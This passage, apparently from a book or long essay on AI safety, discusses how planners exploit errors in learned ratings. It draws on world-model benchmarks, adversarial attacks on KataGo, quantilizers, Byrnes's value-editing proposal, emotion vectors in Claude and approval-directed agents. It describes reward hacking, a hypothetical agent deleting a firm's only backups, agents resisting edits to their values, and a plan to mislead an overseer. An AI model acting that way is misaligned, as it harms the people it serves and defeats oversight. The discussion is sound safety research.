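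The round-trip check compares the actions with the prediction. Tian and colleagues trained a small network g to work backwards, from two consecutive states to the actions between them. The world model predicts one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five. For a plan with H blocks, the check computes

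$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,$$

where ẑ_t is a predicted state and s(a_t) is the sum of the actions the plan contains at that step. The planner adds a weighted r to the predicted cost. If a plan calls for a huge push but the predicted states show a small movement, the network reads back a small push, and the mismatch counts against the plan.

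The check can miss some bad plans as long as it makes bad plans score worse than good ones often enough to steer the search. On Wall it raised final success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%, without retraining the world model. It added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. A version that tried to recover each single action, which the two states do not determine, reached a final success of only 0.64.

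Where planners already kept nearly all the problems they solved, the check brought no significant gain, and in several of those cases measured success was lower. The check is also a learned term in the score, so a planner's search can in principle find its errors too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. That is still far above the 0.28 without it, but the drop suggests that on this task the check slows the decline rather than stopping it.

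All these ratings measured closeness to a goal, not harm. The same process should affect a harm rating, because a planner that minimises a sum of learned terms can get a lower total from an error in any of them. But the round-trip check would catch only some of the resulting failures. If the firm's agent predicts that a command will remove ten files when it will remove ten thousand, a similar check might detect the mismatch between the command and the prediction. If the agent correctly predicts that the backups will be gone and the rater scores that as harmless, the command and the prediction match, so the check finds nothing.

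*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a test that did include safety. It studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The system draws N candidate actions, rates each for safety and for progress on the task, and takes the highest-rated one. As N grew, the system increasingly chose candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

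### Search error and model error

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) attributes at least 55% of the failures in standard tests to the search rather than the world model. It calls a failure a *search error* if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would avoid it, and a *model error* if no such planner would.

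Yin and colleagues got this figure by building a better planner. The world models take actions as input in blocks of five, and neighbouring actions in the training data are usually similar. The released planners draw each of the five at random, so the actions largely cancel out and the search seldom tries a large movement in one direction. The new planner draws one action per block and repeats it for all five steps. This cut failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes. The 74 avoided failures are 55% of the original 135, or at least 38% after allowing for chance.

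The two studies largely agree once we allow for their different terms. Yin and colleagues count it as a search error when a planner misses a good plan or chooses one that the model overrates, as long as another planner would have avoided the mistake. By that definition, most of the failures that Tian and colleagues fixed by stopping the Wall search after 11 rounds would be search errors, even though a flaw in the model made them possible. Yin and colleagues also used a different setting, the official version of Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins, and lets the agent replan. Under similar conditions, Tian and colleagues found almost no difference on Wall between the planner alone (0.88) and the planner with their check (0.89).

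Yin and colleagues also saw a planner choose overrated plans. On 24 block-pushing problems, they compared a planner that carries out the average of its best candidates with one that carries out only the top-scored candidate. Both planners used held actions.

| Plan carried out | Problems solved | Predicted cost | Cost actually reached | Moves outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best candidates | 21 of 24 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
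| Single top-scored candidate | 6 of 24 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

Here, averaging kept the plans within the range that the model knew. The top-scored candidate did four times worse than the model predicted.

The studies differ on how common each fault is. Yin and colleagues improved on released planners that had stayed within the training range, so most of the improvement probably came from finding good plans that those planners had missed. Both faults matter for a harm rating. Better search helps when a planner misses Plan A and may choose a worse plan instead. If the planner finds a version of Plan B with a mistakenly low harm score, it needs a better rating or a less greedy choice.

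### Superhuman Go programs

Such errors can survive for a long time in a system that performs superbly on average. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, evaluates positions with a neural network and searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

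The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's network rates these cyclic groups so inaccurately that it typically gives KataGo an over 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

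Deeper search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With a million visits per move, KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developers then began to include cyclic positions in its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. For the other, they changed the type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. One result in the table comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, published by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the attacks.

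| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
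| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different attackers, so they do not form a trend. But every defence fell to an attacker trained specifically against it, often with a small fraction of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and some new attacks failed against deeper search. One beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, the defenders kept learning to resist particular versions of the ring without learning the general idea, which a human beginner can learn.

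Rating errors ought to be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact, the choice of moves is limited and the programs are already superhuman. A harm rater for a firm's computers has none of these advantages.

The comparison is limited because a separate attacker trained for a long time to find KataGo's errors, while a planner looking for a way to cut a bill may search for only a few seconds. But the search against a rating can also include training, since a policy prior like TD-MPC2's learns to propose highly rated actions. When the agent tries those actions, the results correct the agent's value function. They don't correct a fixed harm rater, so a prior that learns to satisfy one is in much the same position as the Go attacker.

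"More search" can mean looking further ahead or comparing more candidates, and the Go results also show the difference. KataGo benefits from looking further ahead because it can replace its network's guess about a position with the exact consequences of the moves. Comparing more candidates without checking any of them more thoroughly gives the planner more chances to choose one with a mistaken rating. A planner with a learned world model benefits less from looking ahead because its predictions get less accurate with each step.

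### Remedies

*Searching less* limits the number of errors a planner can find. On Wall, stopping after 11 rounds raised success from 0.39 to 0.56. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect rating must eventually make results worse, and offers a method, HedgeTune, for finding the best amount of selection. Finding that amount requires knowing the true results, which is an obstacle for harm ratings. Tian and colleagues could run their plans in a simulator thousands of times, but the firm cannot delete its backups to learn how many rounds of search make its planner dangerous. Searching less also finds fewer good plans, and on Cube, stopping early helped much less than the round-trip check.

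*Capping the task score* limits how much a single error can add. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded rating prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but warn that bounds can distort the goal, since a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses. This suggests capping only the task score, because a cap on the harm penalty would penalise a catastrophe no more than a mishap. If no plan can earn more than 7 points for its task, a penalty of 8 keeps any plan as dangerous as B below zero, provided the rater recognises the danger.

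*An ensemble* uses several models and penalises plans on which they disagree. If two raters each miss 10% of harmful plans independently, both miss only 1%, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions of a harmful plan passes falls from 88% to 18%. But models that learn from similar data tend to share mistakes. On Wall, an ensemble of five world models reached 0.61, better than one model but well short of the round-trip check, perhaps because all five had learned from the same wrong labels. The Go attack also worked, though far less often, against programs not used in its training. Without adjustment, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, so an ensemble of Go programs would have shared some of the blind spot.

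*Pessimism* lowers a plan's rating when the rater has reason to be unsure of it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the system lowers an answer's score according to the prediction error. On school mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising with this correction as the number of candidate answers grew, whereas under ordinary selection it rose and then fell. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a different form of pessimism avoids the decline. It also shows that any method's performance is limited by how often the underlying model proposes good answers and by the rater's average squared error.

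Pessimism works only if errors come with detectable uncertainty. On Wall, the predicted endings of the bad plans looked entirely familiar, so a penalty on unfamiliar endings would have missed them. KataGo was most confident when it was about to lose. When the rating measures harm, pessimism also means treating unfamiliar plans as dangerous, which pushes the agent towards doing nothing.

*Sampling from the highly rated plans* instead of taking the top one makes it less likely that the most overrated plan is chosen. A soft version chooses at random but favours high scores, as the agent in the shopkeeper example did. Lowering a setting called β makes the choice more even. In the robot experiments with safety scores, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared several values of β with 75 candidates. No single value gave both the most safe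 completions and the fewest violations under every type of rating error, so the benefit was modest.

A stricter version, which AI-safety researchers call a *quantilizer*, guarantees a limit on the risk of catastrophe however the rater scores plans. The agent draws plans from a source that people already trust, such as a model of what competent staff would do, and picks at random from the top-rated tenth. Any given plan is then at most ten times as likely to be picked as it was to be drawn from the source. If one plan in 10,000 from the source is catastrophic, the risk is at most one in 1,000, even if the rater gives catastrophes its highest scores. With that same rater, a planner that drew 10,000 plans from the source and took the top-rated one would have a 63% chance of choosing a catastrophe.

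The limit has to apply to every plan separately. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the *average* departure from trusted behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is not enough when rating errors are heavy-tailed. An agent can behave normally almost all the time and, on rare occasions, choose a plan with a huge rating error. Its average rating can then be arbitrarily high while the average departure stays close to zero and the true value doesn't improve.

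The guarantee limits performance, because a quantilizer will rarely find a plan much better than its source would produce. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. An agent that made 1,000 independent decisions, each at the limit of a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, so the trusted source has to be much safer than it would need to be for a single decision.

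## Giving concepts a positive or negative value

A cost critic like SPOWL's learns that something is harmful only after the agent has done it, often thousands of times. Steven Byrnes has proposed a way to avoid this in planners built like the human brain. Once such an agent understands the world well, it has internal representations of many things people care about. Designers could find one of these representations and raise its value directly, so that plans to promote the thing it represents score well and plans to destroy it score badly. The agent would not need a separate classifier or any experience of the harm.

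### Thoughts and their valence

In Byrnes's design, a learned world model generates *thoughts*, which can be plans, memories, things the agent sees, or mixtures of these. A value function then gives each thought a valence, which determines whether the agent keeps it or replaces it with another, generated partly at random. Byrnes roughly identifies the world model with the cortex and the value function with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Hard-wired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards from which the value function learns.

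The agent rates thoughts rather than actions, so one action can get different ratings depending on how it is described. Someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym may like the thought "I'll keep my New Year's resolution" and dislike the thought "I'll go to that cold, smelly room". In the firm's case, the agent might drop the thought "delete the only copies of these records" but keep "clear out unused storage", even if both describe Plan B. TD-MPC2 doesn't have this weakness, because it scores predicted states rather than descriptions of them.

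Byrnes uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, to explain how concepts normally acquire valence, their positive or negative value. The first bite brings a large reward, which raises the valence of whatever thought is active, here "myself eating prinsesstårta". From then on, any thought that activates this concept has some positive valence. An idle memory of the cake has a little, a workable plan to order one has more, and lifting the fork has the most. Because each step towards eating the cake raises the valence, the agent moves from daydreaming to planning to buying.

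One reader objected that a vivid daydream should activate the concept more strongly than a dull but useful step, such as looking up a cash machine on the way to the shop. Byrnes replied that some signal in the brain must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, and that the value function learns early in life which of them lead to reward. He doesn't say what the signal is. This matters for his proposal because an agent without one might spend its time imagining a good world instead of working towards it.

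Experience trains this value function much more strongly than information does. Byrnes has read that cocaine produces intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it because he has never tried it. An agent that has only read about lost backups could be equally indifferent to losing some. Editing the value directly would give the agent the aversion that reading did not.

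### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes introduces the edit with a human example. An impressionable teenager hears the person they most admire say that the moon is the best thing there is, and takes this to heart. Thoughts about the moon now have a strongly positive valence, so the teenager collects moon cards, puts up moon posters and dreams of going there. Nobody had to reward these activities one by one, because the thought of each one includes the moon and so becomes more positive too. People value concepts this way all the time, and Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI plausibly would too, though he admits that it makes little sense to call the moon itself good or bad, because it is neither an action nor an outcome.

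He suggests doing the same with an AI's concept of "human flourishing". Designers would first train the AI until it had learned the concept from human language. They would then look for the internal activity that represents it, for example by recording which artificial neurons become active when someone in a video says the words. Next, they would study when else those neurons are active and what they connect to, in case they represent a different concept, such as people talking about flourishing. Finally, they would set the value of this activity extremely high, and perhaps set every other value to zero.

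The edit has to come after the agent understands human flourishing but before it is both willing and able to resist the edit. Byrnes hopes the gap between the two will be long enough, and suggests keeping the agent in a closed environment or beginning with a stage in which it only learns to predict data and takes no actions.

Byrnes chose flourishing partly because it is easier to locate than the obvious alternative, "I am being helpful and accepting correction". To find the activity behind that thought, designers would have to identify moments when the agent was sincerely helpful, but an agent that was only pretending would behave the same way. The agent can observe flourishing in other people, and the concept has familiar examples, unlike philosophers' more elaborate definitions of a good outcome. Byrnes thinks the target must be a single concept in the world model, because a definition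 with several steps has no single value to edit.

### What averaging gets wrong

As a rough model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average over its parts:

$$v(\text{thought})=\sum_i w_i\,v_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where v_i is the value of part i and w_i is its weight, which depends on how much attention that part gets. The table uses invented values and gives all the parts of a thought equal weight.

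| Thought | Values of the other parts | Valence if the moon is worth 0 | Valence if the moon is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trip to the moon | trip 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| A moon poster on the wall | poster 1, wall 1 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| A supervillain blows up the moon | supervillain −5, explosion −2 | −2.3 | 1.0 |

The first two rows give the right results, but in the third, coming to love the moon changes the thought of its destruction from unappealing to mildly appealing. This happens because the average reflects whether a thought involves the moon, but not what happens to the moon in it.

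Giving "destroy" a very negative value, d, doesn't solve this. If the moon is worth 10, the thought "destroy the moon" has the valence (d + 10)/2, which is negative only if d is below −10. But someone might also have to destroy an asteroid to save the moon. If the asteroid is worth 0, the valence of that thought is (d + 0 + 10)/3, which is positive only if d is above −10, so no value of d gives both thoughts the right sign.

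Byrnes expects the order of events to make the difference. To imagine the supervillain's plan, a person pictures the moon first present and then absent, and he thinks such a thought takes the opposite sign from the moon itself. He relates this to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent compares each forecast of reward with the next one, but he leaves out the details and is unsure of some of them. A simple version would rate a thought by the change it describes:

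$$v(\text{change})=v(\text{after})-v(\text{before}).$$

Losing the moon then scores 0 − 10 = −10. Stopping the asteroid scores 10 − 0 = +10, because the agent expects the moon to be gone without the plan. An agent that endangered the moon to rescue it would score −10 + 10 = 0, so it would gain nothing.

The same rule changes the choice in the computing-bill example. Suppose the designers give intact backups a value of 10 and a lower bill a value equal to the plan's task score, which is 9 for Plan B and 6 for Plan A. Simple averaging gives Plan B (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5. Plan A involves idle servers, worth 0, and a lower bill, so it gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3. Plan B wins because it is about backups, which the designers wanted to protect.

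To score the plans as changes, take the average value of the backups and the bill before and after each plan.

| Plan | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete idle test servers | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (10 + 6)/2 = 8 | +3 |
| B: delete unopened backups | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 | −0.5 |
| B, if storage prices rise and it is worth 20 | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (0 + 20)/2 = 10 | +5 |

The agent now rejects B and chooses A. But in the last row it chooses B again, so a high value on a concept acts as a weighted penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. The calculation also assumes that the agent thinks about the loss. If it pictures only "unused storage" disappearing and the bill falling, the backups are not part of the thought and their value has no effect.

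### Why the other values cannot all be zero

Giving everything except flourishing a value of zero would prevent any other gain from outweighing it. However, the agent would then have no direct reason to do anything else, including recharging its battery.

In principle, an agent could find a reason to recharge by planning. The thought "I'll recharge, and later use the power to help people flourish" includes flourishing, so its valence is positive. An agent that knew everything could rely on this reasoning alone, but a real agent can't trace every small action to its distant effects.

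Means to a valued end therefore need some value of their own. Byrnes thinks the brain provides this automatically. If keeping a to-do list leads to something valuable a few times, the list becomes appealing too, though less so than what it leads to. If flourishing is worth 100 and value shrinks by a tenth with each step away from it, a step right before flourishing is worth 90, the one before that 81, and one ten steps away about 35. The agent can then act on these stored values without working out the whole chain each time. Byrnes suggests letting the agent's old values fade after the edit while this process gives new value to whatever serves flourishing.

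Byrnes concedes that the agent could then reflect on its life and decide to pursue a means to human flourishing, such as a useful habit, at the expense of flourishing itself. He hopes the agent will choose flourishing because it will still have the highest value. The three-state example from Marklund and colleagues suggests that having the highest value may not be enough to ensure this if part of a useful step's value also counts as reward. Byrnes describes valence in the brain as a mixture of value function and reward, so his design might have the same fault.

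He also describes a way to monitor such an agent. Designers could give it several value functions, one for each basic drive, such as curiosity or concern for others, and combine them with a simple formula. They could then see which drive made a plan appealing, even if they didn't understand the plan. A plan to reorganise a hospital that scored well on curiosity and poorly on concern for patients would be a warning. Designers can check only what they chose to measure in advance, and the scores are only as accurate as the learned forecasts.

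### A mediocre plan

Byrnes calls his plan mediocre and says he can't predict what the agent would do. The agent's concept of human flourishing would be a loose set of associations, and the agent would rate plans by how well they matched that set. It might stop people from enhancing their own bodies and minds, because the result would no longer look much like *human* flourishing. The associations could also stop agreeing with each other as the agent learned more, and Byrnes's plan gives designers no control over what the agent would value then. No person or animal has had motives of this kind, so we have no example to compare the agent with.

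He would count the plan as a success if it led to a future much better than the present, even if that future fell well short of the best possible one. He has no strong reason to believe that the plan would succeed or that it would fail. If someone published a dangerously capable brain-like algorithm tomorrow, he would propose roughly this plan because he knows of nothing better. He researches how human social instincts work and hopes this will help him improve on it.

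Byrnes is still more hopeful than some of his colleagues. As he understands the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, Soares thinks it at least 90% likely that developers would fail to give an advanced AI anything close to the goal they intended. Byrnes thinks editing a value has a decent chance of getting part of the intended goal into the agent. Their disagreement is hard to settle because no AI of the kind they are discussing exists yet.

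### People stop planning at a large loss

Researchers have tested whether negative valence affects planning in people. *Models of morality* (2013) describes three systems that evaluate actions. One searches through the likely outcomes, as a planner does. Another stores values from past experience, so that pushing a door seems good and pushing a person seems bad. The third, the *Pavlovian* system, produces reflexes of approach and withdrawal.

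In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether this third system interferes with the first. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two keys leading to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a known amount. They had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible, and in half the trials they had to commit to the whole sequence in advance. With eight moves there are 256 possible sequences, too many for anyone to check.

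Some moves brought a large loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 points depending on the volunteer's group. A gain of 140 could follow it. In the 70-point group, going through the loss to reach the gain earned 70 points overall. Someone who stopped thinking at the loss would see only −70. If p is the chance of stopping there, and whatever comes later then counts as zero, the route seems to be worth

$$-70+(1-p)\times 140,$$

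which is negative whenever p is more than one half.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices and found that volunteers were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than after other moves. This was true of 14 of the 15 people in the 70-point group, 12 of 16 in the 100-point group and 14 of 15 in the 140-point group. A model that included this tendency, plus a learned attraction to boxes that had yielded high rewards before, predicted 91% of choices. A model that assumed volunteers always looked ahead to the end predicted 77%.

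The habit didn't reduce the 140-point group's earnings, because an equally good route always avoided the large loss. It cost the other groups money, and the 70-point group lost the most, yet people in all three groups did it to a similar extent. Huys and colleagues therefore regard it as a reflex rather than a calculated shortcut. Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't explain it. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the tendency to stop remained after the researchers allowed for this. People could still plan through a large loss when few moves remained, but were less willing to when it came deep in a long sequence.

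A planner with this reflex would have something like a veto inside its search. It would stop evaluating Plan B at the loss of the backups and never count the savings, so a rise in storage prices couldn't change its choice. Stopping early would also save computation. In one three-move example, stopping at the large loss nearly halved the work. But the planner would miss plans that do a small harm to prevent a larger one, as surgery does. The experiment tested losses to the volunteers themselves, so it doesn't show that people stop planning when they foresee harm to someone else.

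Dropping every unpleasant thought would be dangerous in another way. An agent that notices a failing backup disk has to keep thinking about the problem long enough to find a solution. People can do this, and sometimes can't stop worrying even when they want to. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that can hold a thought in place despite its negative valence. An artificial planner would need an equivalent, or a strong aversion to harm could make it ignore warnings.

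### Aversion to pretend harm

A second experiment did concern harm to others, although nobody was hurt. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested whether people dislike harmful actions only because of their results. They told volunteers to hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer, smash his hand with a rock, fire a gun in his face, draw a knife across his throat and smack a baby against a table. The volunteers knew that the shin was a plastic pipe, the hand and knife were rubber, the gun was a metal replica and the baby was a doll.

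Of the 108 people recruited, some performed these actions, some watched another person perform them, and the rest performed harmless actions with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance rises under some kinds of stress. The table shows its average rise above each person's resting level.

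| Group | While waiting to act or watch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

Before the first action, people about to perform the harm reacted about twice as strongly as people about to watch it. If they were reacting only to the thought of a suffering victim, the two groups should have reacted equally. Cushman and colleagues conclude that the actions themselves had become aversive, perhaps because people learn early in life that hitting is followed by crying.

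The evidence is moderate. Individuals varied widely, the researchers had to leave 33 people out of the physical measurements, and volunteers who watched reported feeling about as bad as those who acted. But in this experiment and an earlier one, people with stronger physical reactions were somewhat less willing to approve of harming one person to save several (correlations of −0.32 and −0.31).

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) describes this as *model-free* learning, in which an action keeps the negative value it got from past results even when the person knows it will be harmless this time. Such a rating has an advantage for safety because it doesn't depend on predicted consequences, so a mistake in the world model can't remove it.

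But this aversion depends on the action looking harmful. Cushman and colleagues warn that people may feel no aversion to signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb, because neither movement resembles violence. Most of a computer agent's actions don't resemble violence either. The command that deletes a firm's only backups looks much like the one that deletes a temporary file, so a rating learned from how past actions looked would probably miss the difference. Byrnes's proposal instead attaches the value to what is at stake, which would help with unfamiliar actions as long as the agent recognised the stakes.

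Aversion also doesn't determine what people do. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, volunteers acted out dilemmas with a robotic device or in virtual reality, and one set-up included a device that felt like a human body. They chose to harm one person to save others more often than people who only gave a moral judgement. The aversion seems to count against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it, much as they can outweigh the value of the backups in the last table about the firm.

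### Immoral options that seem impossible

Negative value may also keep some options from coming to mind. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, gave people short stories about someone with a problem and asked which solutions were possible. In one, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The proposed solutions include hailing a taxi, sneaking onto public transport, selling his car for a ride and teleporting. The 144 proposed solutions across all the stories were ordinary, unlikely, physically impossible, immoral or irrational. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to think.

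Both groups called ordinary actions possible, but people who had to hurry called many more immoral actions impossible. According to Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), people called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible when they had time to reflect, and as many as half when they had to hurry. Phillips's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, in TheScienceBreaker, gives almost 40% for the hurried group, but that figure appears to also include irrational actions, for which the effect was smaller. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the same effect in a preregistered replication.

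The quick answers seem to affect other judgements too. Phillips (2017), describing the studies, reports that when people decide whether someone was forced to act, they rely on this quick sense of what is possible rather than their considered view. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed related research in *How we know what not to think* and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

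This resembles the policy prior in TD-MPC2. If the firm's agent had learned to give deleting backups a low value, it would seldom propose Plan B, and the final comparison would seldom have to reject it. Cushman suggests that rarely considering such options helps people behave well, because an option may start to look tempting once someone admits it is possible. It would also leave a planner's search with fewer harmful candidates that the rater might overrate.

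The effect is a weak safeguard, though. Even in a hurry, people recognised at least half of the immoral options as possible, and with time to think they recognised most of them. An agent that plans for longer would presumably find them too. The participants were also judging what a character in a story could do, not choosing for themselves.

Together, the three experiments support Byrnes's claim that learned values affect planning before any final comparison of options. They give much weaker support for the edit itself, because people's aversions come from years of experience and inborn social instincts, and none of the studies gave anyone a new value and then observed their planning.

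### Valence signals in language models

Researchers can make such changes inside a language model. In 2024, Anthropic found the pattern of activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model Claude and amplified it. Claude then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, and when asked about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge. Editing one concept can therefore affect behaviour very broadly. But the researchers made the concept more active without making it more valued, and thinking about something constantly doesn't necessarily mean valuing it.

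Later work at Anthropic comes closer to editing valence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to, say, "blissful" or "hostile".

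These vectors differ most along a dimension close to what psychologists call valence. This dimension runs from fear and sadness to joy, accounts for 26% of the variation, and has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. When a cheerful user reports taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams makes the "terrified" vector more active.

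To test whether these signals affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair, in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

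They then added a vector to the model's activity while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the altered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, those more strongly correlated with preference tended to have larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

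This is good evidence that a valence-like signal inside a language model can change which option it picks. However, an extra 212 points would still leave fraud far below formatting tables, so a change of this size is more likely to alter close choices than to reverse strong preferences. Adding "blissful" to a harmful option should also strengthen the model's preference for that option, so access to such a signal would be as useful for removing an aversion as for creating one.

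The model was also only stating preferences between short descriptions, not predicting a plan's results and rating them. In other tests, though, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors affect behaviour, including how often the model cheats on tasks, uses blackmail or flatters users. They call these patterns *functional emotions* and stress that these patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

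The researchers had to add a vector while the model was reading an option, whereas Byrnes's edit would change a stored value once and affect every later thought. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current text. They looked for a signal that tracks a character's emotional state throughout a conversation and found no convincing one. A language model may therefore have no single place where it stores how good or bad a concept is.

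AI models may process positive and negative value in different places. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) studied openly available language models and found that they process negative outcomes mainly in their early layers and positive outcomes in the middle and later ones. Reversing the valence while keeping the topic the same produced opposite responses, so the responses didn't depend on topic alone. If valence in a more capable planner were split this way, designers who raised the value of human flourishing would have to check separately that the planner had come to rate losing it negatively.

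## Rating plans by an overseer's approval

An *approval-directed agent* chooses the action that its present overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. This leaves each judgement to a person, so nobody has to define harm beforehand. The overseer can object to harm in whatever form it appears. If designers instead raise the value an agent places on a concept such as human flourishing, they have to choose the concept in advance and accept whatever the agent associates with it.

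### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s. In *Approval directed agents*, he calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates the rating R(a) that Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\big].$$

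Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, because Arthur predicts what he would say. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and Arthur can make a choice in a fraction of a second by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought.

The drawback is that Arthur can't use an idea Hugh wouldn't appreciate. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best. Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could judge small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. The imagined Hugh could have assistants and powerful computers. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

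Christiano argues that mistakes in this design do less damage than mistakes in an agent's goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work and people soon notice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Arthur also has no fixed ratings to protect. A planner that foresees a change to its harm penalty may obstruct it, but Arthur would obstruct a change only if he expected Hugh to approve of his doing so.

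Whether Arthur takes a risk depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano recommends penalising excess caution only slightly. If Hugh always gives a detour 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99, so Arthur takes it. Hugh therefore has to judge how bad a disaster would be and reflect that in his ratings. Designers of other planners make the same judgement when they set λ.

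### Why it has to be the present overseer

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares this design with the observation-utility agent, which judges every plan by the goals it has now and so gains nothing by editing them. If one of those goals is to please a person, the agent can still gain by changing the person. An approval-directed agent removes that incentive too, because the person judges any plan to change them before they have been changed.

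Suppose the firm's finance director oversees the agent and rates plans from 0 to 10. Under Plan E, the agent misleads the director into thinking the backups are worthless and then deletes them.

| Plan | Director's rating today | Director's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete idle test servers | 6 | 6 |
| C: renegotiate the contract | 5 | 5 |
| E: mislead the director, then delete the backups | 1 | 9 |

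An agent that seeks future approval chooses E, while an approval-directed agent chooses A because the director does not want to be misled, even by a lie that would work.

### An imitation of the overseer

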